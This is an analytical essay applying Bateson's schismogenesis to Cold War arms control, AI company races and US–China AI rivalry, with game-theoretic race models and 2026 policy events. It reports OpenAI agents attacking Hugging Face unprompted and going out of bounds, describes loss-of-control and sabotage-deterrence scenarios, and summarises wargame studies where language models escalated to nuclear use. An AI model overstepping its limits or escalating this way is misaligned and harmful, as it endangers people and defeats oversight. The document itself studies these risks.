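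Bateson's 1935 list also left out economic strain, though he later mentioned fatigue and shortage of energy. The Soviet economy was already struggling under Leonid Brezhnev, yet the stockpile kept growing. By 1991, those who wanted cuts could use the strain as an argument. Many senior Soviet officials doubted that Bush was sincere, but one official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Even then, the defence minister, a former air force officer, blocked a proposal to give up nuclear bombers altogether. Economic strain seems to have helped Gorbachev win the argument for cuts, but the cuts also required someone who wanted to argue for them.

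Rivals did not always need new leaders to reverse an escalation. Kennedy and Khrushchev eased the tension they had brought to a crisis. A new leader was not always enough either, since the United States did not match Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing in 1985. In October 1991 he announced another halt, for one year, and members of Congress from both parties responded with a bill to suspend American tests. Congress passed it as part of a spending law, and Bush signed it in October 1992 although he disliked the limits on testing. Bateson's theory describes how one nation reacts to another, but in this case Congress answered Gorbachev against the wishes of the president he had been dealing with.

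## AI companies racing each other, 2013–2026

Governments decide how many missiles to build, but private companies build the most capable AI systems, and a company that slows down may lose customers as well as its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a simple model of such a competition two years before OpenAI was founded. It was a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats to human survival.

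### Trading safety for speed

In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

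Suppose there are two teams, with µ and e both at 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with safety at 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008. But its AI is now 0.01 more likely to fail, and because the team already had an even chance of winning, it loses 0.005. It is still better off overall, so it makes the cut. At a safety of 0.5 the gain and the loss are both 0.005, so the teams stop there, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With n teams the equilibrium is s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

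Armstrong and his colleagues remark that teams might reach this point gradually, with each trimming its precautions a little in response to the other's cuts. If two teams start from complete safety and take turns choosing their best reply, the first drops to 0.82, the second to 0.70, the first to 0.62 and the second to 0.57. Each move undercuts the other team by about three-fifths as much as the move before, and both teams approach 0.5. In Bateson's terms this is symmetrical schismogenesis that levels off, although Armstrong and his colleagues do not mention him.

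Their most surprising result is about information. With µ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions heavily, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions when the second team is close behind.

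Extra teams usually increase the danger too, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The model holds enmity (e) constant, whereas Bateson would have expected the race to increase it. Two teams that do not know their capabilities take full precautions, a safety level of 1, when e is 0.5. If years of rivalry then raise e to 0.75, safety falls to 0.67, and if e reaches 1, safety falls to 0.5, even though the technology has not changed.

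### What the models of 2025 and 2026 changed

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a disaster that would ruin every competitor may not be enough to slow them. Suppose that the first system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it, and that the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 for every company. Each company then has an expected loss of 100 whether it comes first or second, so only the prize for being first affects its choice. The same would be true if the loss were a million. This reasoning assumes that someone will build the system soon in any case. If waiting made the system safer and the rival might wait too, the expected loss would affect the choice.

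Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's AI is more capable than that knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. For example, suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 4 per cent if both keep pace with safety knowledge. With a constant risk of disaster while racing, both do better by holding back if that risk exceeds about 6 per cent a year.

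They may still not hold back, because each would like to get ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends, as in the stag hunt, on what each firm expects the other to do.

They also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information from the 2013 model. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so learning about a rival can tempt a team to cut corners but cannot reassure it about the future. Firms that watch each other over time can see whether their rivals are still showing restraint.

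Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. With three companies racing, it would take 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power they may devote to making AI more capable would stretch this to 69 months.

In Gan's model, each company weighs a month of delay against the risk it removes, measured in points on a scale that adds up the monthly risks. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.25 points, enough to make up for the delay in profits. A company acting alone counts only a third of the risk its own speed adds, so its threshold is 0.75. It would also lose ground to its rivals by delaying, which raises the threshold by another 7.5, to about 8.3 points, or 33 times the threshold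 under the common rule.

| Situation | Share of computing power spent on advancing AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 81% |
| One of three slows to the common-rule pace | 0.06% for that company, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

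These figures are not evidence that rivalry drives actual companies, because Gan assumed that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on advancing AI, and then set the strength of the rivalry to produce that result. The 75 per cent risk from racing comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk is 25 per cent instead, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

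Plans like Osgood's begin with small unilateral steps, but under Gan's main assumptions, a small cut by one company draws no response from its rivals. Only a large cut makes them slow down, and even then the company achieves 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. The companies in Gan's model respond to the danger and to their chances of winning, but they do not come to trust each other. The strength of their rivalry stays the same throughout the race, as enmity does in the 2013 model.

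### Do the companies react to each other's reactions?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a loop in which one company's breakthrough or cut in safety testing pressures the others to match it. Some of the best evidence for such a loop comes from companies' product release dates and the reasons they gave for the releases.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's managers soon declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023 Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. After Google released Gemini 3 to wide praise in November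 2025, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI, which released a new model within two weeks.

Over three years, Google reacted to OpenAI, and OpenAI reacted to what Google had built in reply. Nadella's remark resembles the taunts of the Iatmul initiators. Reading these exchanges as schismogenesis is an interpretation, because the executives spoke only of competition. Their explanations may also be unreliable. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said the code red had helped the new model but was not the reason for its release date. These are also the cases that journalists noticed, and a release that goes ahead as planned is not news.

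Companies have also made their precautions depend on their rivals. OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce the adjustment. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its own policy so that its readiness to pause depended partly on how far ahead of its competitors it was. If several companies have clauses like these, one company could use another's cut in precautions to justify its own, and the other could then cite that cut to justify a further one. But a company could also adopt such a clause because it expects restraint on its own to achieve much less than a common rule would, as in Gan's calculation.

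OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. But the number of competitors grew, partly through quarrels among people who feared a careless race. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. When Iatmul villages split, the people who left set up the same rival groups elsewhere. The AI founders had new principles, but they entered the same contest, and in most of the models an extra competitor makes it more dangerous. The 2013 model treats the number of teams and the enmity between them as fixed, though rivalry seems to affect both.

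Matching can also raise standards, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one for better practices and another for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the best practices are still badly inadequate, which would make this a poor trade.

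Spending is weaker evidence that the companies are reacting to each other. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its development while its owner was supporting calls for a slower pace. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. Companies would raise such sums if they feared falling behind or if they expected many customers. In 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, which fits either explanation.

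### The restraints of 2026

Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter on 28 July 2026. In the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control it. Because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. More than 1,100 people eventually signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, another signatory, said the letter helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge matters in a stag hunt because each hunter needs to know that the other would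 also prefer to stay.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had set aside years of feuds to endorse a slower pace. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators.

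The first step fits Osgood's approach, since Anthropic announced it, acted alone and invited others to match it. The evaluators could also carry out the inspections that make larger concessions safer. But admitting evaluators does not slow a company down, so Altman gave up fairly little by matching the step. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could choose to withhold what they developed.

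Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed that the whole industry needed to slow down. In August he had called for steps that would "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes these words as an example of the belief that a race with China is under way. Yet on 29 September, Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg said at the White House that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended.

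Each company promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board, to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The accord has no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common government-appointed auditor or single way of testing. It also doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, audits that raised the share of computing power companies devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent would lower the risk from 75 to about 54 per cent. But the companies would also race harder, raising the share they use to advance AI from 50 to 75 per cent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would lower the risk to about 4 per cent.

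OpenAI had meanwhile paused parts of its training in August and September after its agents went out of bounds, and it shelved a model it had planned to release in October. On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident had caused the delay, that smaller experiments continued, and that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if safeguards were not ready. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, but they did not announce a matching delay.

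| Step | Did a rival answer in kind? | What prompted it? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Staff of rival companies signed together | Fear of losing control as AI research speeds up | Nobody, since it was a request |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved release, August–September | No | Its own systems' misconduct | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators, September | Yes, OpenAI promised the same | Faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face | Nobody, though evaluators can report breaches |
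| White House accord, September | Six companies promised the same thing | Shared concern about safety and public confidence | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | No, OpenAI replied with a proposal | Safeguards that needed more work | Nobody outside Anthropic |

The matched promises were symmetrical in Bateson's sense because the companies did the same thing. In a reciprocal relationship, they would take turns in different roles. Anthropic and OpenAI had done this in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's public models and published the results.

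Most of the steps responded to a danger the companies shared, and Bateson was certain that a shared danger could restrain rivals. But he was thinking of dangers from outside, and the companies produce this one themselves. It may therefore work more like the Iatmul uncle's threat in his 1958 account, with more capable systems causing more alarming incidents and the alarm slowing the companies that build them. Such a correction can fail if it comes too late or is too weak. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, and the promises came in September. By early December there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. The correction also depends on small incidents coming before a catastrophic one.

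By then Amodei had stopped relying on voluntary matching. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture", arguing that the rules would impose fixed costs that big companies could absorb and small ones could not. In 1985 American officials had similarly treated Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests, an offer to stop the arms race, as a move in it.

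### Is it a race?

Profit, demand and technical opportunity could explain much of this conduct even if the companies were not reacting to each other. If customers pay more for better models, and new chips and methods make such models possible, every company will release them quickly whatever its rivals do. Their releases and budgets would rise together, just as two countries' military budgets can rise together out of habit.

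In Gan's model, companies that are not competing to be first would devote only 0.33 per cent of their computing power to advancing AI if the risk from racing were 75 per cent, and 5.2 per cent if it were 25 per cent. The model does not show whether customer demand alone would drive companies as fast as that competition does, because Gan leaves what customers pay for AI services out of the companies' aims.

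Google's behaviour before ChatGPT is a better test. Google demonstrated a conversational system called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not offer a chatbot to the general public until after OpenAI had done so. This favours the race reading, because Google already had the technology. But ChatGPT's rapid growth also revealed demand that Google may have underestimated. The two explanations could be separated by a case in which a rival made an impressive advance that few customers wanted. If a company still hurried its own work in response, it would be reacting to its rival rather than to the prospect of sales.

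Profit may also explain the calls for restraint. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions a cynical reading of Amodei's first essay as marketing for Anthropic's stock market flotation. That reading fits the November delay less well, because Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after the flotation, when it already had the money. A reputation for caution may still attract customers and staff, and Amodei's own account of the Race to the Top depends on this.

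Another objection is that, although the companies compete, an individual company would not gain by racing. In a 2023 article that Rendall and his colleagues cite, the researcher Katja Grace argued that AI differs from an arms race because whoever builds an uncontrollable system first has won nothing. If executives believe this, they are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance could be enough to slow them down. Several quickly endorsed Amodei's essay and its call for pacing, which is some evidence that they do believe it, but they did not slow down much. They may have doubted each other's words, or they may have valued a lead even at some risk to themselves.

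Bateson's theory would differ from all these explanations if the race had changed what the companies want. Two OpenAI documents suggest that it did. In its 2018 charter the company promised to help a careful rival, but in its 2025 policy it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards in response to a careless one. By 2025, however, OpenAI also had many new investors, managers and customers, who could have changed its aims without any rivalry. With the same access as employees, the outside evaluators may be able to find better evidence. They could compare a company's plans for release dates and safety tests before and after a rival's announcement, and check whether managers gave each other the same reasons they gave the public.

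## The United States and China in AI, 2017–2026

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 are all American, so their promises do not bind any Chinese developer. An American company that does not want to slow down can therefore cite China as a reason, as can a president who does not want to force it to. By the time of the accord, the two governments had been responding to each other's measures on AI and computer chips for several years.

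### The moves and the reasons for them

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for developing AI. Two months earlier AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. The council wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It noted that the major developed countries already treated AI as a matter of national competitiveness and security. It also gave reasons that had little to do with rivals, such as the need for new sources of growth and the strain of an ageing population.

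These were the main measures, with the reasons that officials gave for them:

| Date | Measure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's AI development plan | Other countries' AI strategies, and growth and ageing at home |
| October 2022 | American limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to China | China's military, its surveillance and its AI ambitions |
| July 2023 | Chinese export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips | China's national security |
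| November 2024 | A congressional commission's call for a crash programme in AI | Chinese competition |
| December 2024 | American limits on fast memory chips, then a Chinese ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States | China's military on one side, the American limits on the other |
| July 2025 | American plan entitled "Winning the Race" | Rivals' ambitions, and jobs and industry at home |
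| August 2025 | China's "AI Plus" policy | Productivity and public services at home |
| October 2025 | Chinese controls on rare earths, then an American tariff threat | Military uses and American restrictions on one side, the Chinese controls on the other |
| December 2025 | American permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China | American jobs and revenue |
| September 2026 | President Trump's rejection of calls for new limits on AI | America's lead over China |

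The export controls look most like an exchange in which each side reacts to the other's reactions. When the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export controls, cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, which China had announced in a plan five years earlier. When China banned some exports to the United States in December 2024, its Commerce Ministry cited limits the United States had imposed the day before.

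Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because officials may cite a rival to win votes and money, or avoid citing one for the sake of diplomacy. In 2023 the Chinese ministry denied that its licences targeted any country, although it had announced them three days after the Netherlands, under American pressure, limited sales of chip-making machines.

American officials also changed their aims. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in some technologies, including advanced chips. The United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Adding the aim of a fixed lead to Bateson's equations produces only steady growth, but Sullivan's new aim had no upper limit. Bateson would expect a rivalry to change its participants' aims in this way, but a government that wanted only safety might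 also change its aims like this if it thought chips had become more important in war.

Chips and minerals also test Bateson's view that mutual dependence restrains rivals. The United States and its allies make the best chips, while China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, so the two countries need each other for different things. This dependence seems to have held them back in October 2025. The United States had just extended its trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China then announced that it would require licences even for foreign goods containing small amounts of its rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. Three weeks later he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and both governments suspended their new measures for a year.

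But the quarrel also gave each country a reason to end its dependence on the other. That same month the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other technologies. In 1935 Bateson had watched European nations cut the trade that tied them together. If China learns to make its own advanced chips and the United States finds other sources of minerals, their dependence on each other will restrain them much less in the next quarrel.

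The measures did not always become harsher. In April 2025 the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it allowed them again. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns. Rendall and colleagues see the later decision to allow sales of the more powerful H200 as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

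### Are they racing for the same thing?

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that does most mental work at least as well as very capable people. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

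Chinese policy documents mostly aim for a large AI industry and wide use of AI, which a country can achieve without being the first to build a system that surpasses people. The 2017 plan set a target of more than a trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry by 2030. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's leading committee, that AI development should concentrate on applications. Under the "AI Plus" policy, the State Council wants new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

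There is, however, some evidence of Chinese interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to "general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Some Chinese companies are more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. The two countries' companies may therefore have more similar aims than their governments do.

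Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though they limit this judgement to what China says and does in public. They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the idea of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in exaggerating the threat.

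A government short of advanced chips might also emphasize applications because it cannot win a contest of scale, and its aims might change if it had more chips. The sale of better American chips offers a partial test. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would presumably want every chip it could get, so China's pressure on companies not to buy the H20 is evidence against such a race. But the Chinese government might have accepted a delay to support its own chip makers for a longer contest.

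Symmetrical schismogenesis requires each side to respond to the other with the same kind of behavior. The United States and China have done this with export controls, but not clearly with superintelligence, because only the United States has had official advisers publicly call for a race to AGI.

American belief in a race could still create one, just as an adviser who mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma can bring about the arming he expects. By writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", Trump made it harder for China to believe that the United States would hold back. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if this view takes hold. The race would then begin even though China did not have the aim that Americans had attributed to it.

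### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States must compete fiercely to stay ahead. He feared that superintelligence would let a dictatorship make itself permanent. He also thought that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to take extra time over safety, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

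The 2013 model of competing AI teams supports part of this, since a team that knows it is far ahead has little reason to cut its precautions. But the size of the lead depends on how the rival responds. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and a crash programme speeds it up by 12 months. If China does not respond, the lead grows to 24 months, and the United States can spend a year on safety and still finish a year ahead. If China also speeds up by 12 months, the lead is still 12 months, and a year spent on safety uses up all of it. Both countries would also reach superintelligence a year earlier.

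Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and could then intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly might help a dictator within the United States. In their view, an administration that has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would pursue the goals people give it may not use any of its lead to work on safety.

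### The triple risk

In October 2026 Rendall and his colleagues described three dangers of a race. The first is that the United States, like any country, may lose it.

The second is war. AI could shorten the time to make decisions in a crisis, and weaker states might be tempted to automate the launch of nuclear weapons. Governments can count missiles but can measure the abilities of AI systems only roughly, so two sides might each believe that they would win. A cyberattack might also have weakened one side without its knowledge. If AI seemed likely to find submarines and mobile missiles, or to make missile defence reliable, a government might want to strike before it lost its deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that countermeasures could defeat these technologies, but fear of the technologies could make governments quick to attack even if he is right. Taiwan, which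 makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a conflict between the United States and China.

The third danger is that people lose control of AI altogether. This danger is new, because missiles do not acquire goals of their own. A race would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

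Rendall and colleagues think the most feasible remedy is safety research, which one country can do alone and share. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, just as none would have gained from a stolen Soviet bomb. But unlike a lock on a bomb, a method for making AI follow instructions can also make the technology more useful and therefore more tempting to build. In Gan's model, better safety likewise led AI companies to race harder unless a common rule limited their speed.

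The argument is strongest against starting a race if China is not already racing. It is weaker against someone who believes China will race whatever the United States does, because for that person the first danger, losing, is a reason to hurry. The third danger still applies to both countries, but it restrains a government only if its leaders believe in it, and Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

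### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different way to prevent a dash for dominance. "Superintelligence Strategy" argued that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke China, and that a state would sabotage its rival's project if the rival was about to gain control of superintelligence. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on model training, then extend to attacks on power supplies and finally the bombing of data centres. If both countries know this, neither should try for dominance. The three men called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already roughly described the great powers' position. To keep it stable, they recommended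 that states make clear how they would respond to particular acts, and build data centres away from cities.

Suppose that a successful dash is worth 10 to a state and that sabotage would leave it 5 worse off. The threat of sabotage should then deter the state if the chance of sabotage is above two-thirds. If success is worth 100 and the loss is still 5, the chance has to be above 95 per cent. Deterrence is therefore hardest when the prize is largest, and the proposal rests on the idea that the prize is enormous. A threat of nuclear war would increase the possible loss, but the saboteur would suffer too, so its rival might not believe the threat.

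Critics have doubted both the detection and the attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied that mutual sabotage of AI "probably won't work". Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless computing. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, since the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962.

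The arrangement could produce its own spiral. A country that fears sabotage will guard its data centres, disperse them or put them underground. This would look to the rival like preparation for a dash, just as McNamara expected missile defence to look like preparation for an attack. The rival might then attempt sabotage earlier, which would give the first country more reason to hide its work. Clear rules about what provokes a reply would help only if both governments could tell a precaution from a dash.

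### The dialogue of September 2026

Officials from the two governments had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Three days later the commission published its call for a Manhattan Project.

Trump hosted Xi in Washington in September 2026, and afterwards each government described an agreement on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which China's State Council called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the American name does not necessarily limit the talks to systems that surpass people. Both texts say the dialogue will cover risks and benefits, and mention a separate channel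 for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

In November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said they were still setting up the incident channel. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. He did not announce any limit on what either country may build.

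In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions, which shows why an incident channel is useful. If American agents broke into a Chinese company in the same way, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether the American government had sent them. Suppose they initially see a 30 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate, and expect Washington to send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents and to falsely claim an accident after 40 per cent of deliberate attacks. By Bayes's rule, a warning would lower the estimated chance of a deliberate attack to 16 per cent, and silence would raise it to 72 per cent.

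But a government can warn only of accidents it knows about. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 opinion article, Lee and Hedlin point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that the White House accord does not either. If Washington hears of only half the accidents, it can warn of at most 45 per cent of them. The Chinese estimate then falls only to 28 per cent after a warning and rises only to 32 per cent without one, so Beijing learns almost nothing from the channel.

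China's internet regulator has recently required safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. But several ministries share supervision of AI companies, and Lee and Hedlin find no central body that specialises in AI safety. The American testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Lee and Hedlin expect binding agreements that each side can verify to take a long time.

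The channel would be reciprocal in Bateson's sense, and he thought reciprocal dealings were a weak defence against rivalry. But like the "hot line" of 1963, it is meant only to prevent a war caused by misunderstanding.

### Language models in the place of governments

Researchers have also had AI models play rival states in simulated crises. The same crisis can be run many times, unlike a real one, but the players are programs trained on human writing.

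*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models that are now obsolete. In each run, one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis. In all of them, the nations' average military capacity rose, even though disarming would have improved their standing abroad and their political stability. Nuclear attacks were rare except in runs with a version of GPT-4 without safety training, where they made up about 7 per cent of actions.

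Rivera and colleagues call these arms-race dynamics. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and they gave some of the nations conflicting goals from the start. To test whether the nations were responding to each other, one could freeze seven of the arsenals and see whether the eighth nation still armed.

The crisis game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is closer to symmetrical schismogenesis because two players respond to each other over many turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be different. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. After one player made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the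 time. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available.

The rules explain some of this. The player who escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap in escalation, and a large enough gain won the game. If both escalated equally, neither gained territory, but both lost forces. The game resembles the arms game in which a lead is worth more than it costs, and also a boasting match, since only the difference between the two sides counts. A game that rewarded both sides for settling might have produced more concessions.

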